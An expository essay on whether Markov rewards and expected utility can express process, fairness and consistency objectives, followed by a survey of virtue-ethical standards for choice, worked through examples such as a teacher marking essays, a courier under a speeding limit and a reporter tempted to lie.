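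*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) applies the same point to risk. It argues that if people's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what they ultimately value, and not just a way of pursuing good outcomes, then their behaviour over a series of choices does not show them to be irrational. The hospital is in that position if it values Ann's chance for its own sake. It would do worse by its own ranking if it kept tossing until the kidney spoiled, but not if it tossed once and accepted the result.

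## Objectives over policies and sets of policies

A teacher has two essays to mark, one after the other, and can mark each strictly or leniently. She accepts either standard, as long as both students get the same one. Her objective is a set of acceptable policies, containing "strict both times" and "lenient both times" but neither of the mixed policies. Reinforcement learning usually scores each step separately, and no such scores can express her objective.

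### Scoring one step at a time

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an act, and receives a numerical reward. The state and the act determine how likely each possible next state is. The teacher's states are "first essay on the desk" and "second essay on the desk", and her acts are marking strictly (A) and marking leniently (B).

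A Markov reward depends only on the current step. The value of a policy is the expected total of its rewards from the starting state, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later.

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. If this holds for Markov rewards, then scoring individual steps can capture any concern for process, for example by penalizing each foul.

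### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis by separating what a designer wants from how she conveys it to a learning agent. In their set-up, the designer starts from one of their three kinds of task and looks for a Markov reward that expresses it:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward expresses the set if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for best.
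- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The values must put the policies in that order.
- An ordering of histories of a fixed length, which may also leave gaps. The total rewards must put the histories in that order.

A Markov reward can sometimes meet the first task but not its stricter version. Suppose a head teacher wants at least one of the two essays marked strictly. If AB means strict on the first essay and lenient on the second, then AA, AB and BA are acceptable and BB is not. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for each strict marking gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which separates the acceptable policies from BB. But no Markov reward can make the first three tie and still put BB below them, as the stricter version requires.

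Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. But in an environment with only one state, for example, a designer can express any set of acceptable policies by giving the acceptable acts a higher reward than the others.

### Why no reward fits the teacher

Let r₁ be the reward for marking the first essay and r₂ the reward for marking the second. The four policies have these values:

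V(AA) = r₁(A) + γr₂(A)

V(BB) = r₁(B) + γr₂(B)

V(AB) = r₁(A) + γr₂(B)

V(BA) = r₁(B) + γr₂(A)

Each of the four rewards appears once in the first two lines and once in the last two, so

V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA)

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. Therefore, no Markov reward can express the teacher's objective. The same proof applies to orderings of policies, because "AA and BB above AB and BA" is one. It also applies to orderings of histories, because each policy here leads to exactly one history.

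Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must choose a different act in each of two states. They show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not help. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

The obstacle disappears if the reward for the second essay can depend on how the teacher marked the first. If she gets 1 for the second essay when she uses the same standard as for the first, and 0 otherwise, then AA and BB have value γ, while AB and BA have value 0. The designer can keep the reward Markov by splitting the second state into "second essay, first marked strictly" and "second essay, first marked leniently".

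So the teacher's preferences are consistent. A utility of 1 for AA and BB and 0 for AB and BA represents them, and she can rank lotteries by expected utility. They seemed inconsistent because the description of the states left out something she cares about.

Adding memory to the states can greatly increase their number. With thirty essays, there are 2^30 possible records of the teacher's marking, more than a billion. But she needs to know only whether she has been strict so far, lenient so far, or inconsistent, so three memory values are enough after the first essay. How much of the past the states must record depends on the objective, and for a simple standard of conduct it may be very little.

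### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method for finding a suitable reward. In a known environment, one can calculate how often a policy takes each act in each state, on average and with later steps discounted. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. The requirement that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in which only the rewards are unknown, and linear programming, a standard technique, can solve many of these inequalities together.

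For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare the acceptable ones with their unacceptable neighbours, which differ from some acceptable policy in just one state. Changing the act in one state at a time can improve any policy that falls short of the best. If a suitable reward exists, the best policy is acceptable, so a series of these improvements from an unacceptable policy must pass through one of the neighbours. Any policy that beats all the neighbours therefore beats all the other unacceptable policies too.

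The method either finds a reward or shows that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. This requires that rewards can be any number. If they are limited to a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1, the problem for orderings of policies is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three acts. In nearly all the environments, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike. This fits the teacher's case, where the two acceptable policies differ on every essay.

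A single policy is much easier to express. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward of +1 for every act the policy prescribes and −1 for any other act makes the policy optimal. It is harder when several quite different ways of acting are equally acceptable, or when the designer also wants to grade how bad the unacceptable ones are.

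### The axioms behind step rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, but the utilities of different histories need not be related. Three further axioms, each stronger than the one before, relate these utilities.

| Axiom | What it requires | Utility of a history |
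|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The ranking of possible futures from a state does not depend on how the agent got there | Each step t adds a reward and multiplies the value of what follows: r(t) + m(t) × u(rest) |
| Additivity | How much better one future is than another does not depend on the past either | The sum of the rewards for its steps |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting state and the final state matter | The value of the final state minus the value of the starting state |

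The teacher violates memorylessness. When she reaches the second essay, she prefers to mark it strictly if she marked the first one strictly, and leniently otherwise.

An athlete might satisfy memorylessness but violate additivity. Suppose a later medal is worth 1 to her after a clean season but only ½ after a doped one, and the states do not record which kind of season she had. She prefers the medal to no medal in both cases, so her ranking of futures stays the same. She is then offered a choice between the medal if a coin lands heads and a different prize, worth ¾, if it lands tails. The past affects only the medal's value, so she chooses the medal after a clean season and the other prize after a doped one.

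A process objective violates path-obliviousness if it ranks two histories differently even though they have the same first and last states. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that only the result matters in chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, but that how the athlete performs matters in gymnastics, figure skating and diving. But a gymnastics judge need not violate the other two axioms, because she can deduct a fixed amount for each fault. Process objectives conflict with additivity only when the value of one act depends on earlier ones, and recording more of the past in the states removes the conflict.

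Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. This does not follow, because knowing that the second essay is on the desk is enough to predict what will happen if the teacher marks it strictly, but not to tell whether strict marking would be fair. Clara's promise to her neighbour raised the same question about ignoring the past.

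In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) aimed to state exactly when the hypothesis is true. They assume that a goal is a preference relation over probability distributions over finite histories, and that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time on, the histories it produces are always at least as good. Under these assumptions, a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. They also formalized the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

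In terms of utility, the fifth axiom says that putting a step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on A and B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Let A be strict marking of the second essay and B be lenient marking of it. If t is strict marking of the first essay, the left side must be positive for the teacher, so u(A) is greater than u(B). If t is lenient marking of the first essay, the left side must be negative, so u(A) is less than u(B). These cannot both be true, so she violates the axiom.

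If γ(t) is 1 for every step, the axiom amounts to additivity. If γ(t) may also exceed 1, it amounts to memorylessness. The theorem therefore covers the athlete whose doped season halves the value of later medals, with γ(t) = ½ for that season.

Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. One can define the reward for a step as how much the step changes the utility of the history so far. The reward hypothesis is then trivially true of any goal that satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, including the teacher's.

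### What a utility over histories cannot express

Even a utility function that assigns a separate number to every history excludes some objectives. The expected utility J of a policy is the average of the utilities of the histories it may produce, weighted by their probabilities. If the teacher marks the first essay strictly with probability p and the second strictly with probability q, independently of the first, then

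J = pq u(AA) + p(1 − q) u(AB) + (1 − p)q u(BA) + (1 − p)(1 − q) u(BB)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so J is a weighted average of the four utilities and cannot exceed the highest of them. In general, following a randomized policy is like drawing a complete deterministic plan by lot before starting, so it can do as well as the best of those plans but no better. A hospital therefore cannot strictly prefer a fair toss if histories record only who gets the kidney.

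The claim assumes that deterministic plans may depend on the past. Suppose a goalkeeper wants to dive once to each side during two penalties but cannot remember the first when she faces the second. Any deterministic policy makes her dive to the same side twice, but tossing a coin each time gives her a 50% chance of success. If she could remember her first dive, she could succeed every time without a coin by diving to the other side on the second penalty. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, likewise notes that randomizing can be strictly better for an agent that sees only part of its situation and has no memory.

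Limits on average behaviour conflict with expected utility, and better memory does not remove the conflict. Suppose a courier wants to deliver as many parcels as possible in a single shift, but her insurer limits the expected number of speeding offences on that shift to one.

| Plan | Expected parcels | Expected offences | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Steady | 22 | 1 | Yes |
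| Rushed | 26 | 2 | No |
| Toss a coin between careful and rushed | 23 | 1 | Yes |

The coin toss is better than every deterministic plan she is allowed to follow, so no utility function over histories can represent her objective. She also violates independence. She prefers steady to rushed, but when each is mixed equally with careful, she prefers the mixture with rushed, because it is allowed and delivers 23 parcels instead of 21. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

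Replacing the limit with a penalty does not help. If each offence subtracts the equivalent of three parcels, the careful policy, the rushed policy and a coin toss between them all score 20. A courier maximizing this score has no reason to avoid rushing, even though rushing breaks the limit. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains more generally that randomizing adds nothing when there is a single numerical objective, but that with several objectives, deterministic policies may miss some of the best available trade-offs.

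### Ranking policies directly

Someone who cares about randomization can rank policies instead of histories. Subramani and colleagues include one formalism that assigns an arbitrary number to each policy and another that assigns an arbitrary number to each probability distribution over histories. Either formalism can rank the coin toss first for the courier.

When two policies differ only in a situation that never arises, a direct ranking of policies is the only way to place one above the other. Suppose two teachers mark every essay in the same way, and only one of them would refuse a bribe, but nobody ever offers them any. Their policies differ but produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Abel and colleagues use a state that the agent never reaches to show that no Markov reward can rank one such policy above the other. Bowling and colleagues treat this case as a violation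 of their assumption about how preferences over histories carry over to policies, not of any of their five axioms. A school may have good reason to prefer the honest teacher if there is some chance of a bribe, but the axioms do not determine whether it may still prefer her if there is none.

Expected utility theory constrains very little when the outcomes are policies. Let C be the courier's careful policy, R her rushed one, and M the policy of tossing a coin and then following C or R. Let L be a lottery in which her manager tosses the coin and assigns her C or R. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires the utility of L to be the average of the utilities of C and R. But M is itself an outcome, so it may have any utility. Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many policies is therefore compatible with expected utility.

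The constraint applies again if the courier treats M and L as the same thing, which is tempting because they give every history the same probability. M must then also have the average utility, so it cannot be better than both C and R. Whether an agent may strictly prefer to randomize therefore depends on whether it may care who does the randomizing.

Pitis argues that it may. In his view, independence is the right principle for chance, where nature imposes a result on the agent, but not for choice, where the agent keeps the ability to do something else. He therefore applies independence only to lotteries over deterministic policies and adds separate axioms for choices. One of them requires the relative probability of two acts to depend only on the difference between their values. Another requires the probability of an act to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. With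 some conditions of monotonicity, these imply that the value of a choice is

expected value of the acts + entropy / β

Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the acts, and β is a positive number that the axioms don't determine. If there are n acts, each with value q, the formula gives q + ln(n)/β, and randomizing evenly among them is strictly better than always taking the same one.

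When β is 1, adding a second dish to a menu of equally good dishes raises the menu's value by 0.69, but adding an eleventh raises it by only 0.10. This fits people who want some choice at lunch but do not care about an eleventh dish. Suzumura and Xu's axioms exclude such preferences. This way of valuing menus also has the familiar problem of counting near-identical options separately. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer. If all eleven are equally good, it picks one of the paraphrases about 91% of the time.

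Pitis's axioms allow a preference for randomizing within a limited form of expected utility, but they do not capture fairness. The bonus for randomizing reflects the value of being able to choose, so a hospital would get the same bonus for tossing a coin between two equally good desserts as for tossing one between two patients.

### Where the reward hypothesis stands

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues gives the conditions under which a Markov reward exists, but it does not settle whether goals ought to meet them. Many goals do not meet them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that such rewards cannot express most multi-objective, risk-sensitive or modal tasks, where modal tasks are those that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the reward hypothesis as a dogma and points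 out that accepting it rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a possible example of values that people cannot compare.

Researchers have tried several ways of relaxing the conditions, including using rewards with several dimensions. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023), such rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies. The teacher needs only two scores. The first gives one point for a strict first marking and one for a lenient second marking. The second gives one point for a lenient first marking and one for a strict second marking. AA and BB get 1 on both scores, while AB and BA get 2 on one and 0 on the other, so she can accept only AA and BB by requiring at least 1 on each.

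The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a teacher who tosses a separate coin for each essay gets an average of 1 on both scores, although she treats the two students differently half the time. A utility function over histories would give her only half the value of a consistent teacher.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) allows lexical rankings of histories, which suit absolute prohibitions. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead lets preferences depend on a summary of the past, such as the standard the teacher has used so far. It also requires dynamic consistency, so an agent can take its past actions into account and still stick to a plan.

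*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), an overview, treats rewards as a language for stating preferences over policies. It lists constrained, lexical and satisficing objectives among the languages that can express more than Markov rewards, and leaves open which axioms goals should satisfy. The main advantage of Markov rewards is computational, since an agent can find its best policy by working backwards one step at a time, without remembering how it reached each state. Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Ease of optimization is a good reason for an engineer to prefer Markov rewards, but it does not make the teacher's objective less rational.

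## Virtue as a standard for choosing

Two teachers may mark every essay alike even though only one would refuse a bribe. An objective over policies can rank the honest teacher higher, but only if someone has already worked out which policies are honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a well-entrenched disposition to notice, value, feel and choose in characteristic ways. An honest person avoids lying because it would be lying, rather than for fear of being caught, and she treats that as a strong reason, though not always a decisive one.

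Someone who wants to choose by honesty could follow any of three standards:

- The virtuous-agent standard: do what an honest person would do.
- The expression standard: do what best expresses honesty now.
- The promotion standard: do whatever produces the most honesty overall.

Suppose Mira, a reporter, is applying to run a school of journalism. The interviewers will ask whether she has ever had to retract a story, and she has. If she lies, she will get the job and teach hundreds of students to check their facts. An honest person would admit the retraction, so by the virtuous-agent standard Mira should too. The expression standard also favours admitting it, but her motive matters. If she admits it only because she expects the school to check, her answer expresses caution rather than honesty. By the promotion standard she should lie, because her lie would lead to far more honesty than it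 takes away.

Rosalind Hursthouse defends a version of the virtuous-agent standard, and Michael Slote defends a version of the expression standard. Copp and Sobel (2004) criticize both in *Morality and Virtue*.

### What a virtuous agent would do

Hursthouse counts an act as right if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. But a virtuous person who lacks crucial information may do something terrible, so Thomas Hurka suggests asking what she would do if fully informed. The definition also needs to exclude acts a virtuous person would do without any moral duty to, such as carrying an umbrella in the rain.

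A more serious worry is circularity. If a virtuous agent is just someone who reliably acts rightly, "do what a virtuous agent would do" means no more than "act rightly". Hursthouse therefore tries to explain the virtues without appealing to right action. She argues that we judge animals by how well their features serve certain natural ends in the way characteristic of their species. Social animals have four such ends, including the continuance of the species and the good functioning of the group. On her account, human virtues are traits that serve the same ends.

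But humans live in so many ways that Hursthouse finds only one way characteristic of them, a rational way, by which she means any way that we can rightly see as good. Copp and Sobel object that this amounts to telling people to do what they have reason to do. Hursthouse maintains that the four ends still limit what can be a virtue. For example, she doubts that equal benevolence towards all species is a virtue, because it might serve those ends less well than ordinary benevolence. However, she also denies that nature determines how humans should be, and Copp and Sobel find no new argument in her book for judging humans by ends she took from plants and animals.

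Another way out of the circle is to start from people instead of a definition. Linda Zagzebski thinks that we want to be like some of the people around us, and work out what the virtues are by comparing these exemplars. But our admiration probably depends on our judgments about acts. Copp and Sobel make this objection to Slote, who treats admirable traits as basic. Most people would not admire a man who was willing to kill strangers to save someone he loved. They know almost nothing else about his character, so they seem to judge the act first.

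The circularity is a bigger problem for a philosopher who wants virtue to explain why acts are right than for someone who just needs guidance. Hursthouse points out that rules such as "do what is honest" already use the names of virtues and vices, and according to the encyclopedia, our list of vices is very long. A person can learn a lot from being told not to be vindictive, tactless or feckless, without a theory of what makes these traits vices.

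### The liar who keeps a record

Robert Johnson's *Virtue and right* (2003) raises a different problem. A habitual liar starts writing down her lies to give herself an incentive to stop. This seems to be the right thing to do, but a fully virtuous person would have no such lies to write down, so the liar is not doing what a virtuous person would do. The philosopher Stichter explains that Johnson means this as an example of "self-monitoring", which is keeping track of one's progress towards becoming a better person.

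Van Zyl notes in *What About Ought?* that past wrongdoing can create the same difficulty. A landlord who has promised one flat to two tenants must break his promise to one of them. He cannot decide which by asking what a virtuous landlord would do, because a virtuous landlord would not have made both promises.

In *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* (2010), McAleer compares the standard to a system of logic that cannot prove every truth. In choice theory, the standard would be called a choice function with gaps, because it covers every set of options that a virtuous agent might face but not those that only people with faults face. Specifying the virtuous agent's whole policy, including what she would do in situations she never reaches, does not fill the gaps. A liar's situation, for example, includes the fact that she is a liar, so nobody in that situation is fully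 virtuous.

One of McAleer's solutions is to count acts as wrong if and only if a vicious person would do them. Taken literally, this makes eating breakfast wrong, since vicious people eat breakfast too, so it would have to cover only acts that come from the vice. Another is to call self-improvement "countererogatory", meaning wrong but still good to do, but it is hard to believe that a liar does wrong by keeping a diary of her lies to improve herself. In *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, Tiberius proposes looking at the virtuous agent's reasons instead of her acts. An honest person cares about not deceiving people, and the liar can keep her diary for that reason.

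Copp and Sobel consider a version that asks what a fully informed and virtuous counterpart of the agent would want her to do in her actual circumstances. The counterpart tells no lies herself but would surely want the liar to keep the record, so this version fills the gaps left by asking what a virtuous person would do. It yields a consistent ranking if the counterpart's wishes are complete and transitive, but the idea of virtue doesn't guarantee that they are.

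### Whether virtue makes acts right

Copp and Sobel accept that right acts may be just those that a virtuous counterpart would want, but they deny that the acts are right because she wants them. If someone is drowning and you can easily save her, you ought to do so because otherwise her life will be wasted. A virtuous person would want you to save her for the same reason. They therefore compare virtue to a telescope that detects what matters, and reject the comparison to a searchlight in a world with no moral features of its own.

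Copp and Sobel's objections to Slote are more damaging. Slote judges an act by the agent's total motivation and holds that people are obliged not to express inferior motives. Copp and Sobel test this on two characters from Philip Pullman's novel *The Amber Spyglass*. Marisa Coulter is cruel and malicious, but she gives her life to save her daughter, Lyra. Since everything Coulter does intentionally expresses a vicious total motivation, it would be wrong for her either to save Lyra or not to. Lyra's overall character is admirable, so by this standard she does nothing wrong even when she lies for fun. Neither of them can use the standard to choose, because it forbids all of Coulter's options and allows all of Lyra's.

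Copp and Sobel suggest that Slote should instead look only at the motives that made a difference to whether the agent acted. Coulter's sacrifice then expresses love, and Lyra's lie expresses her enjoyment of deception. But a man who rescues a drowning woman out of malice towards the person who threw her in still acts wrongly by this standard, even though he ought to save her. Expression is also an awkward standard for choosing, because the man can decide whether to swim but probably can't decide to do it out of kindness.

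The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to the objection that virtue doesn't explain rightness. Talbot Brewer would drop the idea of right action and ask only which acts are better or worse and which virtues they show. Other philosophers point out that "right" can mean best, commendable or merely blameless, and use virtue to explain some of these but not all.

Christine Swanton's target-centred theory gives the most direct answer to the drowning case. In her view, an act is virtuous if it hits the target of a virtue. The target of generosity, for example, is sharing time, talents or possessions in ways that benefit others. If the target of benevolence is helping people in need, the malicious rescuer hits it by getting the woman out of the water, whatever his motive. The danger to her life also helps explain why the rescue is virtuous, as Copp and Sobel want. They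 could still ask why benevolence has that target, and a natural answer would be that people's lives matter. Virtue would then depend on something more basic, but it could still be a usable standard.

An agent may meet a standard better when she is not thinking about it. A kind person visiting a friend in hospital, for example, thinks about the friend. If a visitor instead told her that he came because a virtuous agent would have, she would be no more pleased, as Simon Keller observes, than if he had said it was his duty.

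### Scoring acts by their vices

Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, ask whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism. The standard theory can include honesty only as part of the outcomes. Expected utility then handles risk, and the utilities have to settle any conflict between virtues, so rankings cannot be incomplete.

Colyvan and colleagues conclude that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily. So decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but it may not be ethically neutral either. *What Would Lewis Do?* counts Colyvan and colleagues among philosophers who are fairly optimistic about combining decision theory with non-consequentialist ethics. They also warn that a model may give the right verdicts without capturing the agent's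 motivation. This omission matters more for virtue than for a rule against lying, since a person can obey the rule from any motive.

Wedgwood, in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, attaches the values to acts instead of outcomes. He assumes that acts can be more or less just, beneficent or prudent, and that we can tell whether the gap in justice between two acts is larger or smaller than the gap between two others. An act that is the best available by some virtue gets a score of 0 for the corresponding vice. Every other act gets a positive score according to how far it falls short. The expected overall vice of act A is

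OV(A) = Σᵢ Σ_w αᵢ Vᵢ(A, w) P(w | A)

Here Vᵢ(A, w) is the degree to which act A has vice i in possible world w, P(w | A) is the probability of that world if the agent does A, and αᵢ is the weight of vice i. The best act has the lowest total.

Wedgwood applies this to a case from Seth Lazar. Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill, a business rival, and using his body as a shield. There is a 90% chance that Bill ordered the attack, and if he did, Alice does not wrong him by killing him.

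| Act | If Bill is guilty (90%) | If Bill is innocent (10%) | Expected vice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Bill | 0 | 10 for injustice | 1 |
| Let herself be killed | 10 for imprudence | 10 for imprudence | 10 |

Alice has most reason to kill Bill. If her only aim were to minimize the expected wrongness of her act, she would have to die, because dying would certainly wrong nobody, while killing Bill might. Wedgwood avoids this result by counting prudence as a virtue.

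In another of his cases, a demon tells Ka'eo, who is playing darts, that if he throws and hits the bullseye, 10,000 people will each get a small reward. If he throws and misses, the demon will kill an innocent person. Stopping has a vice score of 2, for failing to help the 10,000. A hit scores 0, and a miss scores 10 (8 for injustice and 2 for not helping). If the chance of a hit is one half, throwing has an expected vice of 5, so Ka'eo should stop. But he should throw if the chance of missing is below 20%, which looks far too reckless. These scores are only illustrative, but with any finite scores, some chance of killing an innocent person is worth taking for the sake of small rewards.

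Wedgwood is inclined to think that Ka'eo would violate the innocent person's rights even if his throw hit, because he would have exposed that person to an unacceptable risk. *A virtue ethical account of making decisions about risk* makes a similar point central, arguing that the ethics of a risky decision depends on whether it was reasonable to take the risk, not on what happened afterward. But Wedgwood's calculation assigns no injustice to a hit. He could give a hit 3 points for injustice, which would raise the expected vice of throwing to 6.5. But these points would have to depend on the odds, since a throw with a one-in-a-million chance of missing is hardly unjust.

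One might be able to redescribe this theory, like many non-consequentialist theories, as ranking whole worlds separately for each agent and time. Wedgwood accepts that the redescribed theory might give the same verdicts, but holds that the goodness of the acts explains them. He distinguishes doing a just act, which can happen by luck, from acting justly, which shows a just disposition. The theory can use either notion, but he leans towards using only the first. In that case it does not distinguish the honest athlete from the one who is afraid of needles, because both do the same honest thing.

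### When virtues conflict

Reasonable people may weight the virtues differently. Suppose another Alice gives injustice nine times as much weight as in the table and imprudence only 0.8 times as much. Killing Bill then scores 9 and dying scores 8, so she lets herself be killed. Wedgwood thinks both Alices may be reasonable, as long as people don't neglect justice or prudence entirely or give one virtue infinitely more weight than all the others.

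If one act is better than another only when every reasonable weighting agrees, the resulting ranking is incomplete. It does not rank killing Bill against dying. The two are not tied, because reducing the imprudence of dying from 10 to 9.9 would break a tie but changes neither Alice's choice. Like the owner of the Fabergé egg, whose preferences had the same structure, someone who changed weights from one choice to the next could trade her way to something worse by every reasonable weighting, unless she took account of what she had already turned down. Someone who keeps the same weights has a complete ranking and avoids this problem. Wedgwood argues separately, in his essay on rational intentions, that rational people need not have the complete ranking of an infinite set of prospects that theorems about expected utility require.

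Wedgwood also uses the range of weightings to define moral wrongness. An act is wrong if it is worse in terms of the moral virtues than every act that is best on some reasonable weighting. It is therefore permissible for the first Alice to die and for the second to kill Bill. But the definition has an odd consequence when there are more than two options. Suppose a passer-by can rescue one or both of two children from a fire, and will burn her hands equally badly either way.

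| Act | Imprudence | Failure to help | Total with equal weights | Total if prudence counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay outside | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rescue one child | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Rescue both children | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

If both weightings are reasonable, staying outside is permissible because it is best when prudence counts triple. Rescuing one child is not best under either weighting, but it isn't wrong by this definition because it is morally better than staying outside. If the passer-by could not stay outside, rescuing one child would be wrong. Removing an option therefore makes a permissible act wrong, which violates contraction consistency even though each weighting ranks the acts consistently.

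Wedgwood allows for acts of this kind, which Elizabeth Harman calls permissible moral mistakes. People ought not to do these acts, for moral reasons, but the acts are not wrong. But many readers will think it wrong to leave a child in a fire for no reason. Egan (2023), in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, “Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics”*, asks why Wedgwood handles wrongness in this way. One could reject his definition of wrongness and keep the scores.

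Egan also doubts that weights can represent every view about how virtues compare. A judge who is more eloquent when announcing guilty verdicts should not trade any amount of justice for eloquence. Wedgwood discusses a judge whose opinion would be wittier if she ruled for the prosecution, and suggests that wit may give her no reason to rule that way. This handles the choice of verdict, but eloquence can give a judge a reason when she chooses between two equally just ways of wording her judgment. If eloquence should break ties but never outweigh justice, the natural representation is a lexical ranking, which no finite weights can reproduce if differences in justice can be arbitrarily small.

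Egan also thinks that the dispute over whether decisions should depend on evidence or causes will arise for virtue, because the formula, like Jeffrey's theory, uses the probability of each world given the act. Suppose it is only 50% likely that Bill is guilty, but Alice knows that she tends to shoot only when she has noticed some sign of guilt. Given that she shoots, his guilt may be 90% likely. The expected injustice of shooting then falls from 5 to 1, although her shooting has no effect on what Bill did. Replacing the conditional probabilities with causal ones would avoid this, and nothing else in Wedgwood's theory seems to depend on the conditional ones.

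Egan's remaining question is whether the framework has much to do with virtue. Someone choosing a house by price, light and distance from work could also score each house on each scale, average over the uncertain facts and try a range of weights. If the method applies this generally, the theory shows that a plural standard can handle risk, but not that the standards of virtue are special.

### Promoting honesty honestly

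*After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer's essay in The Gradient on what kind of agency to give AI systems, combines the expression and promotion standards. Grietzer begins with practices such as mathematics. A mathematician wants mathematics to flourish, but promotes it by doing good mathematics, not by bribing editors. Grietzer sums up this attitude as "promote x x-ingly". He extends it to honesty and kindness, which he treats as practices that apply to everything a person does.

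The rule gives each act a rating for its x-ness, such as how honest it is. The value of an act is then the sum of two terms:

U(a) = f(x-ness of a) + g(expected total x-ness of the agent's later acts, given a)

Both f, which values the honesty of the present act, and g, which values the agent's later honesty, have upper limits, and g's limit is lower. The agent will therefore accept a slightly less honest act for a large gain in later honesty, but will refuse some large sacrifices of present honesty, however much later honesty they would bring. A fuller version adds a third term for the honesty of other people's acts.

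Grietzer does not specify the two functions. Suppose that honesty ratings run from 0 to 10, that f(x) = x, and that g(s) = 4s/(s + 20), which never reaches 4. If Mira admits the retraction at her interview tomorrow, that act would have a rating of 9, and the ratings of her later acts would add up to 10. If she lies, that act would have a rating of 1, but the new job would give her many more occasions for honest work, with ratings that add up to 30.

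| Act tomorrow | Its own honesty | Later honesty | Value tomorrow | Total as seen today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the retraction | 9 | 10 | 9 + 1.3 = 10.3 | 19 |
| Lie | 1 | 30 | 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 | 31 |

Mira tells the truth when the question comes up. The rule also works for Johnson's liar. Spending an evening writing down her lies is at least as honest as spending it watching television, and it leads to more honesty later, so she should keep the record even though a virtuous agent would have no lies to record.

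### Today's Mira and tomorrow's

Today, however, the interview is still in the future, so both her answer and everything after it fall under g. She compares a total of 19 if she tells the truth with a total of 31 if she lies. Since g(19) is about 1.95 and g(31) is about 2.43, today she prefers to lie tomorrow, although tomorrow she will prefer to tell the truth. She would give up as much as 0.48 of today's honesty to commit herself to the lie.

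Her ranking is complete and transitive on each day, but it changes overnight although she learns nothing new, so she is dynamically inconsistent. Whether this leaves her worse off depends on how firmly she can commit herself. Suppose she gives up 0.4 of today's honesty to commit to the lie, and tomorrow makes an excuse to get out of it, which lowers the rating of her admission from 9 to 8. She still prefers this to lying, by 9.3 to 3.4. But by either day's ranking she has done worse than if she had told the truth without first committing to the lie. If she could foresee the excuse, she would not commit herself. If the commitment were unbreakable, she would get the outcome she prefers today but not the one she will prefer tomorrow.

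This is a defect in a rule that someone has to plan by. It arises because the present act has its own term while all later acts share another, not because the rule values honest action as such. One alternative is to discount honesty at a constant rate, so that each day counts for a fifth as much as the day before. The present still matters most, since if Mira performs one rated act a day, all her later acts together can add at most 2.5. Her preference between two plans for tomorrow is also the same today as it will be tomorrow. But honesty a month from now would count for almost nothing, and the habitual liar would have little reason to start a record that took weeks to work.

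Another response is to count the commitment itself as dishonest, since Mira is hardly being honest tonight if she arranges to deceive the interviewers tomorrow. If the arrangement lowers today's rating by more than 0.48, she will not make it. An arrangement that lowers today's rating by 4 points or more is never worth making, whatever it would lead to, because g can never rise by that much.

This stops her from making the commitment, but she still prefers to lie tomorrow. If she learns tonight that her present employer will force her to lie at the interview, the rule gives her a reason to be pleased, whereas an honest person would be dismayed. The rating could also penalize welcoming the news or failing to resist, but then it would have to cover her attitudes as well as her acts. The response also works better for some values of x than for others. For example, a mathematician who agrees today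 to do dull work tomorrow in return for a large donation to mathematics has done no bad mathematics today, so the rating does not count against the agreement.

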